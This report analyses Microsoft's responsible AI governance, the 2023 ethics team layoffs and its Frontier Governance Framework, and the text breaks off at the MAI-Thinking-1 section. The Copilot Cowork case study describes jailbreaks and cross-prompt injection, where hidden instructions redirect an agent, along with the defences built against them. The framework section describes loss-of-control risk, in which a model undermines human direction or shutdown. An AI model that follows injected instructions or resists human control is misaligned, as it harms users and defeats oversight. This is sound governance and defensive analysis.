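# Microsoft's responsible AI governance, the 2023 ethics team cuts and the question of frontier risk

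## Microsoft's responsible AI bodies and what each can decide

Responsible AI is Microsoft's name for the rules, reviews and staff it uses to try to hold its AI products to six principles: fairness, reliability and safety, privacy and security, inclusiveness, transparency, and accountability. The core of the program is an advisory committee called Aether, the central Office of Responsible AI, and an internal rulebook called the Responsible AI Standard. Senior executives oversee the program, and a network of employees in the product groups applies it day to day.

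Microsoft laid the foundations of its responsible AI governance between 2016 and 2019, with cases such as police face recognition in mind. It now also builds products on frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time), including OpenAI's. OpenAI says it aims to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which here means AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive work, though contracts may define the term differently.

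Frontier models bring other dangers. In the University of Washington Information School's *Alum leads Microsoft's efforts to 'get it right' on AI safety* (2026), Steph Ballard, Microsoft's director of responsible AI practice, counts biological and chemical weapons, advanced cyber warfare and the manipulation of people's beliefs among the "frontier risks". Unlike a faulty loan-scoring tool, which harms the people it scores, a model that could help someone build a weapon is dangerous in almost any product. People disagree about whether a program built for ordinary product harms also restrains a company that deploys frontier models, and much of the answer depends on who inside Microsoft can stop a release.

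### From Aether to the Office of Responsible AI

Eric Horvitz, then director of Microsoft Research, and Brad Smith, the company's president, co-founded Aether (AI, Ethics, and Effects in Engineering and Research) in 2016, according to the *Aether Committee* page on Horvitz's website. Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, dates its start to 2017 in Microsoft's *Seven things to know about Responsible AI*. The two dates are compatible because Horvitz's page describes 2017 as the committee's first year of work. That year, an Aether working group proposed criteria for "sensitive" uses of AI, and the committee set up a program to review cases that met them. Microsoft adopted its AI principles in 2018.

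Aether could not issue rules, but in these years its reviewers examined actual products and deals and took the hard cases to the full committee. If questions remained, the committee took them to the senior leadership team, often with several options and the trade-offs of each. Microsoft (2021) credits this process with one well-known refusal. A California police department wanted to run real-time face recognition on body-worn and dashboard cameras during patrols, and Microsoft turned the deal down after the reviewers judged the use premature. The company dates its red line on that use to 2018.

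IT Pro's *Can Microsoft's new approach to AI erase the memory of Tay?* nonetheless describes Aether as a non-binding body with no power to create or enforce policy, and presents the Office of Responsible AI as Microsoft's remedy. The Office was almost certainly created in 2019, not in 2018 as IT Pro says. Crampton, who runs the Office, gives 2019 both in the interview and in Microsoft's *Reflecting on our responsible AI program* (2023), and Horvitz's page gives the same year. IT Pro itself says Crampton has led the Office since July 2019, and Microsoft counts its case reviews from that month.

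The Office took over the Sensitive Uses reviews and, with help from Aether's experts, wrote the Standard. Aether kept the advisory work. Its experts study new problems for senior leadership and the Office, sometimes in cross-company projects called Laser studies, which last weeks or months. According to Horvitz's page, one Laser study examined a pre-release version of GPT-4, the model OpenAI released in 2023, and gave the product team guidance months before general release. So Aether has dealt with frontier models directly, but as an adviser.

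It is harder to tell whether the committee is still active in 2026. Horvitz's page describes its work in the present tense, and Harvard Medical School's *Eric Horvitz*, a short biography, describes him as its current chair, but neither is dated. In 2023 Crampton listed Aether among the groups represented on Microsoft's executive council for responsible AI. But the main text of Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026), a detailed account of the whole program, does not mention the committee. Aether probably still gives advice but has less formal standing than it had, though this is an inference from the report's omission.

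### Who can stop a release

In an undated training course, Microsoft names its senior leadership team as "the final decision-maker" on the most sensitive, novel and significant AI matters. This is the plainest public statement of who has the final say. Several bodies hold authority below that level, and Microsoft has explained their duties much better than their powers.

| Body | Role | Power over a release |
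|---|---|---|
| Aether committee | Advises leadership, the Office and engineering teams | Advice only |
| Office of Responsible AI | Writes company-wide rules and reviews sensitive cases | Takes part in reviews that a project must clear; no public statement that it can refuse alone |
| Responsible AI Council | Oversees the program in quarterly meetings | No public statement |
| Division leads | Put policy changes into practice in their divisions | No public statement |
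| Champions | Advise teams, review impact assessments, escalate sensitive uses | Can raise a case; no stated veto |
| Senior leadership team | Sets principles and settles the hardest cases | Final decision |
| Board's Environmental, Social, and Public Policy Committee | Hears regularly from responsible AI leaders | No stated role in single releases |

The Council consists of corporate vice presidents from engineering, sales and other business functions. Smith leads it with Kevin Scott, chief technology officer and executive vice president of AI. Crampton regards the joint leadership as a strength because it signals commitment from the top and involves the people accountable for carrying out the rules. But the executives who oversee the safeguards also answer for the technology and the business, so a dispute over a profitable launch may go up to people with a stake in launching.

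Champions have even less independence. Their own leadership teams nominate them, they do the work on top of a full-time job, and Microsoft's training course describes their purpose as "informing decision-makers, instead of policing." That suits a program meant to spread good habits among thousands of engineers, but champions would have little power to stop a determined product chief.

The Office is the body most likely to delay a product, apparently by withholding clearance. Microsoft's *Responsible AI*, which describes how the company's own IT organization applies the rules, states that a project goes live only if it "clears all the requirements and reviews." Experts from the Office take part in those reviews when a case is sensitive or involves generative AI. Horvitz's page also mentions "potential gating" by the Sensitive Uses reviewers. Neither account explains what happens if the head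 of a product group refuses to accept the result. Microsoft has not made public who may overrule the Office or whether such a decision is recorded in writing.

Microsoft's descriptions of the Office's reporting line also conflict. Crampton wrote in 2023 that she reported to Smith, but the IT organization's account has the Office reporting "into the Microsoft Board of Directors," which would give it a way around management. The 2026 report supports Crampton's account. It describes responsible AI leaders who "regularly engage" with the board committee to keep directors informed of progress, which doesn't amount to a right of appeal to the board.

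An ethics and society team helped product groups apply the principles until March 2023. The Deployment Safety Board, a joint Microsoft-OpenAI body, reviews frontier models before release.

### How the Responsible AI Standard works

Microsoft issued the first version of the Standard internally in the fall of 2019 and piloted it with ten engineering groups and two customer-facing teams. Microsoft reported that the pilot teams sometimes struggled with the Standard's open-ended considerations and asked for concrete requirements and criteria. Microsoft added these in the second version, published in June 2022.

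In its launch post, Microsoft used the principle of accountability as an example to explain the Standard's design. The principle breaks down into goals, such as impact assessment, data governance and human oversight. Each goal has requirements, the steps a team must take, and the Standard matches tools and practices to specific requirements.

Goal A1, for instance, applies to every AI system. Under requirement A1.1 of the published text, a team must assess the system's impact on people, organizations and society early in development, typically while defining the product vision. The team records its answers in a template from the Office, which Microsoft (2022) also released publicly. Under requirement A1.2, the team must then go through the completed assessment with designated reviewers.

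In the IT organization's account of this process, an engineering team registers its system in an internal portal and names the champion who should review it. Certain answers on the registration form, such as a plan to publish the tool outside the company, trigger extra requirements. Before launch, the team completes a second, much more thorough form, the release assessment, covering the data the system will use, the harms it might cause and the mitigations in place. Specialists from the Office, security and privacy examine sensitive and generative systems. For other systems, the main check seems to be a review by a champion from the same part of the company.

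Under some goals, Microsoft assesses whether a product should exist in its proposed form. Microsoft (2022) gave the example of software that purports to infer people's emotions. Under the Fit for Purpose goal, the company assesses up front whether such a system is valid for the specific use.

To cover generative AI, Microsoft added a separate set of requirements in 2023, and over the next two years it issued guidance on systems that remember users, operate a computer or act with growing autonomy. In 2025-26 the company rebuilt the Standard with contributions from more than 80 employees on over 30 teams.

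The new version has two chapters. The Developer Chapter covers the technology Microsoft builds, and distinguishes between models, platform services that customers build on, and finished applications. The Deployer Chapter, the first of its kind in the Standard, covers other companies' AI applications that Microsoft gives to its employees or offers to outside users. Microsoft 365 Copilot appears to fall under the Developer Chapter even when another company's model powers it, because the application is Microsoft's own.

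The Deployer Chapter contains the firmest prohibition in the public description. Before using an outside application, a team must check whether the use is sensitive or restricted. Sensitive uses go to review, while deployments in restricted categories "cannot proceed." Microsoft does not list the restricted categories in the report.

Within the chapters, core requirements always apply to a given layer of technology, while scenario requirements apply only in particular circumstances, such as those involving frontier models, AI agents or emotionally sensitive conversations. Microsoft can therefore change the rules for agents, for instance, without reopening everything else. Microsoft's *Responsible AI in 2026* (2026) gives the example of cybersecurity, where systems with the most significant cyber capabilities face some of the company's most rigorous measures.

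This is the best evidence that the program has expanded beyond its original scope. The ordinary rules for a team working on a frontier model now include the expectations in Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework, the company's public policy on testing for dangerous abilities. However, the link is only as strong as the framework, and it is difficult to check from outside. Anyone can read the 2022 requirements, but in the 2026 report Microsoft describes the new structure without printing its requirements.

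### Sensitive Uses reviews

A Sensitive Uses review is the closer look that Microsoft takes when an ordinary assessment is not enough. Any one of three conditions brings a product or customer project into the process, and foreseeable misuse counts as well as intended use:

- The system could have a consequential effect on someone's legal status or life opportunities. Microsoft's example is software that prioritizes access to healthcare; credit, jobs, housing and immigration status also fall here.
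- It could cause significant physical or psychological injury, as a faulty safety alert in a factory might.
- It could restrict human rights. A camera system in a public space, for example, might deter people from assembling.

Horvitz's page calls the criteria "remarkably stable" since Aether's working group first proposed them in 2017. They are broad enough to cover many of the concerns about frontier models, since a model that helps an attacker make a weapon could plainly cause injury through misuse. But the review starts from who will use a system, on whom, and with what effect, which is a sensible way to examine a hiring tool. With a general-purpose model, somebody also has to find out what it can do before anyone knows its uses, and the three triggers give little help with that. Microsoft has partly acknowledged this gap. In 2025 the Office started an Emerging Technologies program, which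 examines new capabilities, such as memory and computer use, and gives teams early guidance ahead of formal policy.

The caseload has grown quickly. Microsoft processed just over 200 reviews between July 2019 and January 2021, about eleven a month. It received more than 450 submissions between July 2025 and June 2026, close to forty a month, bringing the total since 2019 to over 1,900. Over 30% of the cases from those twelve months involved agents or similar autonomy, and nearly 30% were custom systems for particular customers. Microsoft separately reviewed nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features in the same period. For these, employees answer a few factual questions, and an automated process routes each product or feature to the relevant requirements.

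One of the cases Microsoft describes in the 2026 report is Copilot Cowork, an agent inside Microsoft 365 Copilot that carries out office tasks on a user's behalf, such as sending email with attachments or scheduling meetings. Microsoft writes that Cowork qualified for review because of its agentic capabilities, but does not specify which of the three conditions it met. Reviewers evidently interpreted the conditions broadly enough to include a new kind of product, which counts in the program's favor.

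The Sensitive Uses team and Microsoft's AI Red Team, which attacks the company's own systems to find weaknesses, identified the main risks as harmful content, inaccurate or unreliable work, jailbreaks and cross-prompt injection attacks. A jailbreak is when a user gets the system to ignore its safety rules. In a cross-prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in material the agent will read, such as a web page, and the agent may follow those instructions instead of the user's.

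The team developing Cowork then ran the evaluations and added safeguards:

- Cowork asks for approval before any action that sends or modifies content, unless the user already gave permission in the original instructions.
- It works within the user's existing permissions and gains no access to further data.
- It flags suspected injection attempts to the user and labels its output as AI-assisted.
- It refuses to evaluate individual employees' performance or to profile people by protected characteristics.

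Microsoft released Cowork to a limited audience in late March 2026 and made it generally available in June.

These are real design constraints, and the approval step in particular addresses the danger that an agent will act on a hidden instruction. It is less clear how much of this resulted from the review. The case study does not separate the changes that reviewers demanded from those the team would have made anyway, or mention any point at which the launch was in doubt. Microsoft reports "a higher degree of resistance" in the tests but gives no scores, baseline or threshold that Cowork had to pass. The developers ran the custom evaluations themselves.

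The totals have the same limitation, because a count of 1,900 submissions doesn't show how many cases reviewers rejected. Neither the 2026 report nor Microsoft's 2021 account, which does mention refusals, gives a figure for products refused, delayed or changed after review. Horvitz's page confirms that reviews led the company to decline or limit "specific customer engagements," including the police contract. Those decisions concerned work for customers, and the 2026 report does not name any of Microsoft's own products that a Sensitive Uses review stopped.

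## The 2023 ethics team cuts and what they removed

A rulebook leaves designers and engineers to work out what a principle such as fairness means for their product. Until March 2023, specialists on the ethics and society team in Microsoft's artificial intelligence organization helped them do that. *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams* (Schiffer and Newton, 2023), published in the technology newsletter Platformer, broke the news of the team's closure, drawing on interviews with current and former employees and a recording of a staff meeting.

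### What the team did

One former employee told Platformer that product staff would read the Office of Responsible AI's principles and not know how to apply them. The team showed them how, the employee said, and wrote rules for situations that no existing rule covered. Its engineers, designers and philosophers also made a role-playing game called Judgment Call, which helped designers who were still developing a product imagine the harms it might cause. The team published the game as part of a larger toolkit.

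The Office already required an impact assessment early in development, but designers could not learn what to change by filling in a form. The ethics and society team could try out a product, describe a specific harm and propose a fix. The best-documented case is a 2022 memo on Bing Image Creator, which uses OpenAI's DALL-E to make pictures from text prompts. In testing, a prompt containing only an artist's name and a medium, such as painting or photography, produced images that were "almost impossible to differentiate from the original works." The team warned of harm to artists and of complaints that would damage Microsoft's brand. It also questioned new OpenAI terms that gave users full ownership of the images they generated, and said that few artists had probably agreed to the use of their work as training data.

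The team proposed several remedies, including blocking prompts that named living artists and creating a marketplace that offered an artist's own work to anyone who searched for their name. Employees told Platformer that Microsoft did neither before it launched the tool in a handful of countries in October 2022. Microsoft replied that it had modified the tool before launch to address the memo's concerns, and that the memo had prompted further work by its responsible AI team. Both accounts could be true, since the memo listed other mitigations, but Microsoft did not identify the changes in its reply.

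The memo is good evidence that the team could spot trouble early. In February 2023, Getty Images sued Stability AI, which makes a rival image generator, over its use of more than 12 million images for training. But the memo also shows that the team had little power. The team's two best-known proposals failed while it still existed, and it seems to have had no way to insist on them.

### The reorganization and the layoff

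The team was at its largest in 2020, with roughly 30 people. A reorganization in October 2022 left about seven. Most of the people who left the team that month moved to other jobs in the company, and Platformer does not give the team's size just before the reorganization, so the difference between the two figures is not the number of people Microsoft dismissed. In a May 2023 post by Natasha Crampton, Microsoft said it had placed former members in user research and design teams.

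John Montgomery, then corporate vice president of AI, explained the decision to the team in the meeting that Platformer heard on tape. Montgomery said the pressure from Kevin Scott and the chief executive, Satya Nadella, was "very very high" to get OpenAI's newest models, and the ones after them, to customers fast, and that much of the team would therefore move elsewhere. One employee asked Montgomery to reconsider, citing the harm the company had already done to society. Montgomery declined because "the pressures remain the same," but told staff that the team was "evolving" and not going away. The "central hub" would hand some of its responsibilities to product teams.

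The few who remained joined daily meetings with the group racing to launch Bing's chatbot, according to Communications Today's *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*, a reprint of a New York Times report from April 2023. In December 2022, Montgomery told them by email that their work was still vital and that more teams would need their help. After the chatbot came out, they recorded worries that users might rely on it too much, believe its mistakes or take it for a person.

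On March 6, 2023, about five months after the reorganization, the remaining members joined a video call that Microsoft had billed as a "business critical update" and learned that the company was eliminating the team after all. The cut affected seven people, according to Crampton's post.

Some reports date the closure to January, including *Big tech companies cut AI ethics staff, raising safety concerns*, a Financial Times article reprinted by Creatori di Futuro. This is probably a confusion with the start of the company-wide layoffs, in which 10,000 people lost their jobs. Platformer's date is much more credible because it gives the hour of the call.

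### The case against the cuts

The critics' best evidence comes from Montgomery, who tied the October reorganization directly to the push for speed. Scott, one of the two executives Montgomery named as the source of the pressure, also co-leads the Responsible AI Council. Sam Schillace, a Microsoft technology executive, also pressed for speed in March 2023, the month of the layoff. He wrote in an internal email that it would be an "absolutely fatal error" to worry now about things the company could fix later.

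On this view, Microsoft got rid of the people best placed to object early when it most needed them. They had just turned to the risks of putting OpenAI's technology into products across the company. The Office's guidelines were not a reliable substitute, since five current and former employees told the Times that Microsoft did not consistently enforce or follow them. One team member told Platformer that the closure exposed both the business and people to risk.

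Josh Simons, a former AI ethics researcher at Facebook, told the Financial Times that ethics teams were "among the only internal bastions" that kept engineers thinking about the people affected. Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organization, called the number of departures across the industry shocking.

Timnit Gebru, who helped lead Google's ethical AI team until Google forced her out in 2020, was harsher. In a Washington Post report that the news site Prasashan reprinted, she said she had come to see companies' internal ethics work as "window dressing." If she is right, Microsoft's team was never much of a safeguard, and closing it removed less than the other critics suppose.

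Montgomery's remarks make it very likely that the need for speed drove the reorganization, but they don't show that anyone wanted to silence the team. A company in a hurry might also move its specialists into product groups for their help, and team members said they generally tried to support product development.

Montgomery was also explaining the October decision, not the March one. By March Microsoft was cutting about 5% of its workforce, according to Popular Science's *Microsoft lays off entire AI ethics team*, and other companies had been closing similar teams. Meta dissolved a group of about 20 in September 2022, and Twitter cut its ethical AI team that November, according to Fortune (2023). Cost-cutting could therefore explain part of the March decision, but it doesn't explain why this team lost all its members.

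### Microsoft's case

Microsoft told Platformer that over six years it had increased the number of people responsible for its AI principles, both in product teams and in the Office. Crampton wrote in her post that Microsoft had learned that "a single team or a single discipline" would not meet its objectives. It had borrowed its model from privacy, security and accessibility, and made people throughout the business responsible for the work. In 2022 it moved ethics specialists into design groups and invested in the team behind Azure OpenAI Service, through which Microsoft's customers use OpenAI's models. It wound down what was left of the old team only after these changes.

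Crampton counted nearly 350 people working on responsible AI, 129 of them full time. For the others it was a core part of a wider job. Against the full-time total, the seven people affected in March come to about one in twenty. (The Financial Times report placed "hundreds" of people in the Office itself, which is almost certainly a mistake, since Crampton's figure covers the whole company.)

She also promised more hiring and more full-time roles, and Microsoft's next figures show both. The total passed 400 in the second half of 2023, an increase of 16.6%, according to Gizmodo's *Microsoft says it released 30 responsible AI tools in the past year*. Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Boosts Responsible AI Team From 350 to 400 Personnel* (2024) reported that more than half of the group now worked on responsible AI full time, so full-time staff must have grown from 129 to more than 200 within about a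 year. Some of the additions were existing employees rather than new hires. Even so, this growth is hard to reconcile with the idea that Microsoft was abandoning the work.

The advocacy group Center for AI Policy disputed how much the total meant. Its *Who’s Actually Working on Safe AI at Microsoft?* (2024) assumed the equivalent of 300 full-time staff and compared them with an outside estimate of 7,133 AI employees in March 2023, which gave a share of about 4% at most. The calculation usefully puts the raw number in context, but it depends on a guess about part-time work, and nobody has established what share would be enough.

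### Can rules and product staff replace the team?

Headcounts can't settle this, because they measure effort rather than influence. Crampton's 350 people worked in policy, engineering, research, sales and other functions. A policy lawyer and an engineer who builds content filters might both count toward the total, and both may do valuable work. But the total doesn't show whether anyone with the old team's skills works with a given product's designers, or whether those designers listen to them.

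Spreading the specialists out has advantages. A specialist who belongs to a design group knows its product and attends its meetings without waiting for an invitation. Rumman Chowdhury, who led Twitter's ethics team until Elon Musk laid her off, told the Washington Post that closer integration could have upsides if companies were serious about it.

A specialist inside a product group, however, probably answers to a manager with a launch date and has fewer colleagues to back up an unwelcome finding. Scattered staff also have more difficulty noticing a problem that affects many products, as the risks of OpenAI's models did. Joanna Bryson, a professor of ethics and technology at the Hertie School in Berlin, told Meyer (2023), in *Microsoft’s A.I. ethics layoffs send a worrying signal*, that she had seen ethical principles embedded across Microsoft on a visit several years earlier. She thought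 the arrangement was "probably not long-term stable" without the extra central team.

Crampton's comparison with privacy and security also has a weakness. A privacy specialist who objects to a feature can often cite a law and the fine for breaking it. In early 2023 the European Union's AI legislation was still a proposal, so an AI ethics specialist had to rely much more on the company's principles and managers' goodwill.

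Still, the old team was not independent either. It belonged to the AI organization, and the executive who relayed the pressure to ship also announced the team's end. Microsoft lost a source of early, specific advice on many products, but the team had no power to stop a launch. Product staff can probably supply much of the routine help. Central rules are a poor substitute for the rest, because the team's most distinctive work was on problems that no rule yet covered.

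The Office has since taken on some of that work. Its Sensitive Uses staff give what the technology news site DIGIT calls "hands-on counselling" on higher-risk uses of AI. In 2024, 77% of the cases they advised on involved generative AI, including voice features in Copilot. This counselling resembles the ethics and society team's work more than a written standard does, but it focuses on riskier cases rather than everyday design.

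The team's approach persists at Microsoft. Steph Ballard, the director of responsible AI practice, trained in value-sensitive design, a method that builds human values into a technology from the start. Ballard now helps set baseline requirements for teams building AI, according to the University of Washington Information School. Nothing public indicates that Ballard's post grew out of the old team.

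A proper test would compare the changes made to products before and after the closure, but Microsoft has published no such comparison. There is also little public testimony from the team's members. Most of it comes from anonymous interviews in the spring of 2023, soon after the layoff, and people who had just lost their jobs or colleagues were unlikely to be neutral about the decision.

Closing the team probably affected Microsoft's handling of frontier risk only indirectly. The team's known warnings concerned artists' livelihoods, false answers and users' dependence on a chatbot. No published account describes it testing whether a model could help someone build a weapon or attack a computer network. The closure left fewer people whose job was to question a release, but it did not obviously remove any expertise in those dangers.

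Staffing could change again. In October 2026 Microsoft offered buyouts to nearly 30% of its workforce while spending billions on data centers (Herrera, 2026, *Microsoft offers buyouts to nearly 30% of workforce in ongoing AI shift*). Because a company has limited control over who accepts a buyout, Microsoft could lose experienced reviewers without deciding to let them go, though the offer is not evidence of a new cut to responsible AI.

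## Whether Microsoft's frontier rules bind the company

Microsoft deals with weapons, cyberattacks and other frontier risks in a separate published policy, the *Frontier Governance Framework*. The first version, from 2025, grew out of voluntary commitments that Microsoft and fifteen other AI labs made in May 2024. A February 2026 revision is now in force.

The policy mainly concerns first-party models, the ones Microsoft develops itself. These mattered less while the company's contract with OpenAI barred it from doing its own AGI research and capped the size of its models, as Fortune (2025) reported. Microsoft now releases many models, including seven at one conference in November 2026 (gen-ai.news, *Microsoft launches seven MAI models at Ignite 2026*, 2026), so readers can compare some of its promises with what it did.

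### From the first test to the release decision

Microsoft tracks five capabilities that could threaten national security or public safety on a large scale:

- **Weapons:** giving significant help to someone who wants to develop and use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- **Offensive cyberoperations:** giving significant help with highly disruptive or destructive cyberattacks.
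- **Advanced autonomy:** completing expert-level tasks alone, including AI research.
- **Loss of control:** undermining human control, so that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a deployed model.
- **Harmful manipulation:** strategically distorting people's behavior or beliefs at scale.

Testing starts with a "leading indicator" assessment, in which Microsoft runs the model on benchmarks in six areas: general reasoning, science and mathematics, long documents, spatial understanding, autonomy and tool use, and software engineering. The benchmarks measure general ability and not the dangers directly, but a model that does poorly in all six areas is unlikely to be much help to a weapon maker. Each benchmark must be hard enough that the best models typically score below 70%, so that a jump in ability can show up in the scores.

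Microsoft runs these tests during and after pre-training (the first stage, in which a model learns from a huge body of text), after the later training that shapes the model's behavior, and before deployment. It then repeats them at least every six months.

A model that shows "frontier capabilities" gets a deeper assessment, in which testers try to draw out the most it can do, for example by fine-tuning it (training it further for a particular purpose), connecting it to tools or running several copies together. Without this step, a model could look harmless only because testers had not brought out its dangerous abilities. The testers also record their assumptions and any doubts about their methods. Microsoft may then consider outside factors, such as how much the model adds to what people can already do with existing tools.

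The result is a score of low, medium, high or critical for each capability. The thresholds are descriptions rather than numbers. For advanced autonomy, they amount to this:

| Score | What the model can do alone | What Microsoft requires |
|---|---|---|
| Low | A few basic tasks, such as software work that takes a person less than an hour | Ordinary responsible AI rules |
| Medium | Harder tasks, such as a few hours of software work, but with human help when complex errors arise | Ordinary responsible AI rules |
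| High | Several days' worth of generalist work, correcting complex errors along the way; or the vast majority of coding tasks at an expert's level | Further review and mitigations |
| Critical | The entire AI research and development pipeline, at a fraction of the labor cost and with a major gain in speed | Further review and mitigations |

The critical level describes AI that improves AI. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs the Microsoft AI division, called this a dangerous capability in November 2026, according to *Really, really nervous* (Abhijith, 2026).

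When a model scores high or critical, Microsoft must reduce the risk to low or medium and test again. It can train the model to refuse certain requests, monitor use or limit the release to trusted users. It must also protect the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work, because a thief who copied them could remove the other safeguards. At the high level, this protection should hold against insiders and most cybercrime groups. Microsoft promises stronger measures at the critical level but acknowledges that the necessary security practices need further work.

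Finally, staff send a recommendation to the "Executive Officers responsible for Microsoft's AI governance program (or their delegates)." In it, they must make the case that the remaining risk is low or medium, that the benefits outweigh that risk and that Microsoft can deploy the model securely. The officers or their delegates make the final decision.

### How much training brings a model under the rules

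Much depends on which models enter this process, and that is determined partly by how much computing goes into them. The measure is the total number of floating-point operations, or FLOPs, not their speed. A FLOP is a single calculation, such as multiplying two decimal numbers.

Microsoft runs the leading-indicator tests on any model covered by the frontier requirements of laws such as the EU AI Act, California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and New York's RAISE Act. Under the EU act, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. California's threshold is 10^26 FLOP.

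Microsoft also tests a model, whether its own or another company's, after "substantial" fine-tuning, which means fine-tuning that uses more than one third of the computing power used to train the base model. If the base model took 3×10^25 FLOP to train, Microsoft would test it after fine-tuning that used more than 10^25 FLOP.

Microsoft may not know how much compute another company used to train its model. It then assumes 10^25 FLOP, which puts the threshold for testing at about 3.3×10^24 FLOP of tuning. This default is cautious for the largest models. If the developer of the model in the example had kept its figures secret, Microsoft would have to test after a third as much tuning.

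The rule is weak because it considers the amount of tuning and not its content. A modest amount of training on the right data could teach a model a narrow, dangerous skill. The threshold also rises with the computing power used to train the base model, so a 10^26 FLOP model could take more than 3×10^25 FLOP of tuning before the rule applied. Microsoft partly addresses this by repeating a model's deeper assessment after significant fine-tuning that might affect a tracked capability, however much computing power the tuning used. But this doesn't cover models that never had a deeper assessment.

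### The case that the rules bind

The best evidence that Microsoft's frontier rules bind the company is its promise to "pause development and deployment" if it finds a risk it cannot sufficiently mitigate, until mitigation practices catch up. The wording is unusually firm. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) found that most companies hedge significant actions such as pausing with phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate." Microsoft also left the promise in place when it revised the framework. By contrast, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) urged Anthropic to reverse a retreat from its own pause commitments.

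Microsoft also places the framework under independent internal audit and board oversight. Employees can report concerns anonymously, and the company promises to protect them from retaliation. The 2026 text is also firmer on outside evaluators. In 2025 Microsoft promised to involve external experts "as appropriate." It now commits to engaging qualified third parties in ways that suit the model's risk. Internal experts who are independent of the development team decide when to bring them in. Some of these third parties may only review tests that Microsoft has already run, which is a much weaker check than testing the model themselves.

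The law gives Microsoft's rules some force. Under the California act, a large frontier developer can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, though Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what would count as a violation. It is also uncertain whether Microsoft has trained a model large enough for the act to apply. In Europe, Microsoft has signed the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, according to Microsoft AI's *Data Summary for MAI-Thinking-1* (2026). Signatories whose models pose systemic risk must give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets set criteria.

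Microsoft is also drafting broader principles for its own models. In September 2026 it opened a public consultation on a draft *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, as announced in Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI in practice* (2026). In the draft, Microsoft rejects a race to all-purpose superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost everything. Microsoft AI had earlier described its goal in similar terms, as AI "within limits" and not "an unbounded and unlimited entity with high degrees of autonomy." The draft is a meaningful statement of direction, and Microsoft intends the Code to guide its model work from 2027, but it is still under consultation and doesn't bind anyone yet.

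### The case that they don't

Loss of control is the most serious gap. Microsoft added it to the tracked capabilities in 2026, along with harmful manipulation, but set no thresholds for either and says it is still researching how to test for them and how much risk to accept. Without thresholds, a model cannot currently be rated "high" on loss of control, so nothing automatically triggers the mitigation and retesting that a high rating would require.

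Microsoft lists loss of control as a risk but has no rule about it. The company has a fair excuse, because nobody has a mature test for this risk. Stelling and colleagues found that safeguards against it were "vastly underdeveloped" across the industry. Microsoft's autonomy thresholds would probably also catch some of the models that are hardest to control.

The 2026 revision also changed several of the framework's practical rules:

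| Rule | February 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Models that get the first tests | Models that Microsoft is optimizing for frontier capabilities or expects to have them, and any model above 10^26 FLOP in pre-training | Models that frontier AI laws cover, and models with substantial fine-tuning |
| Meaning of "frontier capabilities" | A significant jump past the existing frontier in one of the six areas, or better than frontier performance in most of them | No definition |
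| Repeat of the deeper assessment | At least every six months | After a material change to the deployed model's risk profile |
| Review of the framework | Every six months | At least every twelve months |
| Publication of changes | Where appropriate | Within 30 days, for material revisions |

Some of these changes are improvements. The European threshold is lower than Microsoft's old one, and the company added a round of tests after post-training. But dropping regular deeper assessments weakens the rules, since people often find new ways to use a model long after its release. Microsoft says in its change log that it was following emerging industry standards. The missing definition of "frontier capabilities" also matters, because that term determines whether a model gets a deeper assessment.

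Another objection is that company officers judge their own release. The Executive Officers or their delegates approve the deployment and decide whether the assessment was a good-faith attempt to find out what the model can do. The framework does not name them, but Brad Smith and Kevin Scott, who lead the Responsible AI Council, are the most likely candidates. Scott was one of the two executives whose pressure to ship OpenAI's models preceded the breakup of the ethics and society team. Auditors and directors can examine how the process works, but the framework gives them no vote on a particular model. The pause promise has the same weakness, because it takes effect only when Microsoft concludes that it cannot sufficiently mitigate a risk.

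The officers also apply a flexible standard. Microsoft considers how much a model adds to existing tools, including open-weights models, which anyone can download. This is reasonable, since withholding a model does little good if an equally dangerous one is already freely available. But the standard becomes looser as other companies release more capable models. Stelling and colleagues warn that when companies measure risk against their competitors, standards could weaken across the whole industry.

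### What independent graders found

Working at the research organization SaferAI, Stelling and colleagues published the most detailed scoring of Microsoft's policy. They scored the frameworks of twelve companies from 0 to 100% on each of 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. One researcher scored three of the four areas, another scored governance, and two more checked the results for consistency.

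Microsoft received 18% overall, exactly the median. Anthropic came first with 34%, ahead of OpenAI with 33%, and Cohere came last with 8%.

| Area | Microsoft | Median | Highest company score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 7% | 16% | 32% |
| Analyzing and evaluating risks | 13% | 17% | 28% |
| Treating risks | 28% | 21% | 41% |
| Governance | 24% | 20% | 49% |

Microsoft therefore did better than most at describing safeguards and oversight, but tied for last at describing how it finds risks. Only Anthropic documented a position similar to a dedicated executive risk officer, whose job is to manage risk rather than ship products. Such a position would partly answer the objection that officers judge their own releases.

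The low totals look worse than they are because the benchmark is deliberately demanding. A company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would still score only 51%. The researchers also graded documents rather than conduct, so the scores don't show whether a company keeps its promises or has careful private procedures.

The study appeared in December 2025 and does not cover the 2026 revision. Microsoft has since strengthened its approach to identifying risks, the area where it scored lowest. It now describes how it models each risk, including who might cause harm and what technical obstacles they would face, and it lists open-ended red teaming as one way it finds new dangers. A new grading would probably raise Microsoft's score in this area. The effect on the total is harder to predict, because the less frequent reassessments could lower it.

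METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* also covers Microsoft, in a comparison of twelve companies' policies. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, describes what the policies have in common but does not score them, so the comparison can't show whether Microsoft's is adequate.

### MAI-Thinking-1

The reasoning model MAI-Thinking-1 is a good test of the rules. Microsoft released it to selected customers in June 2026 and, according to Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI Thinking 1* (2026), opened it to the public as a preview on August 12. The company reports that the model matches Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of software engineering.

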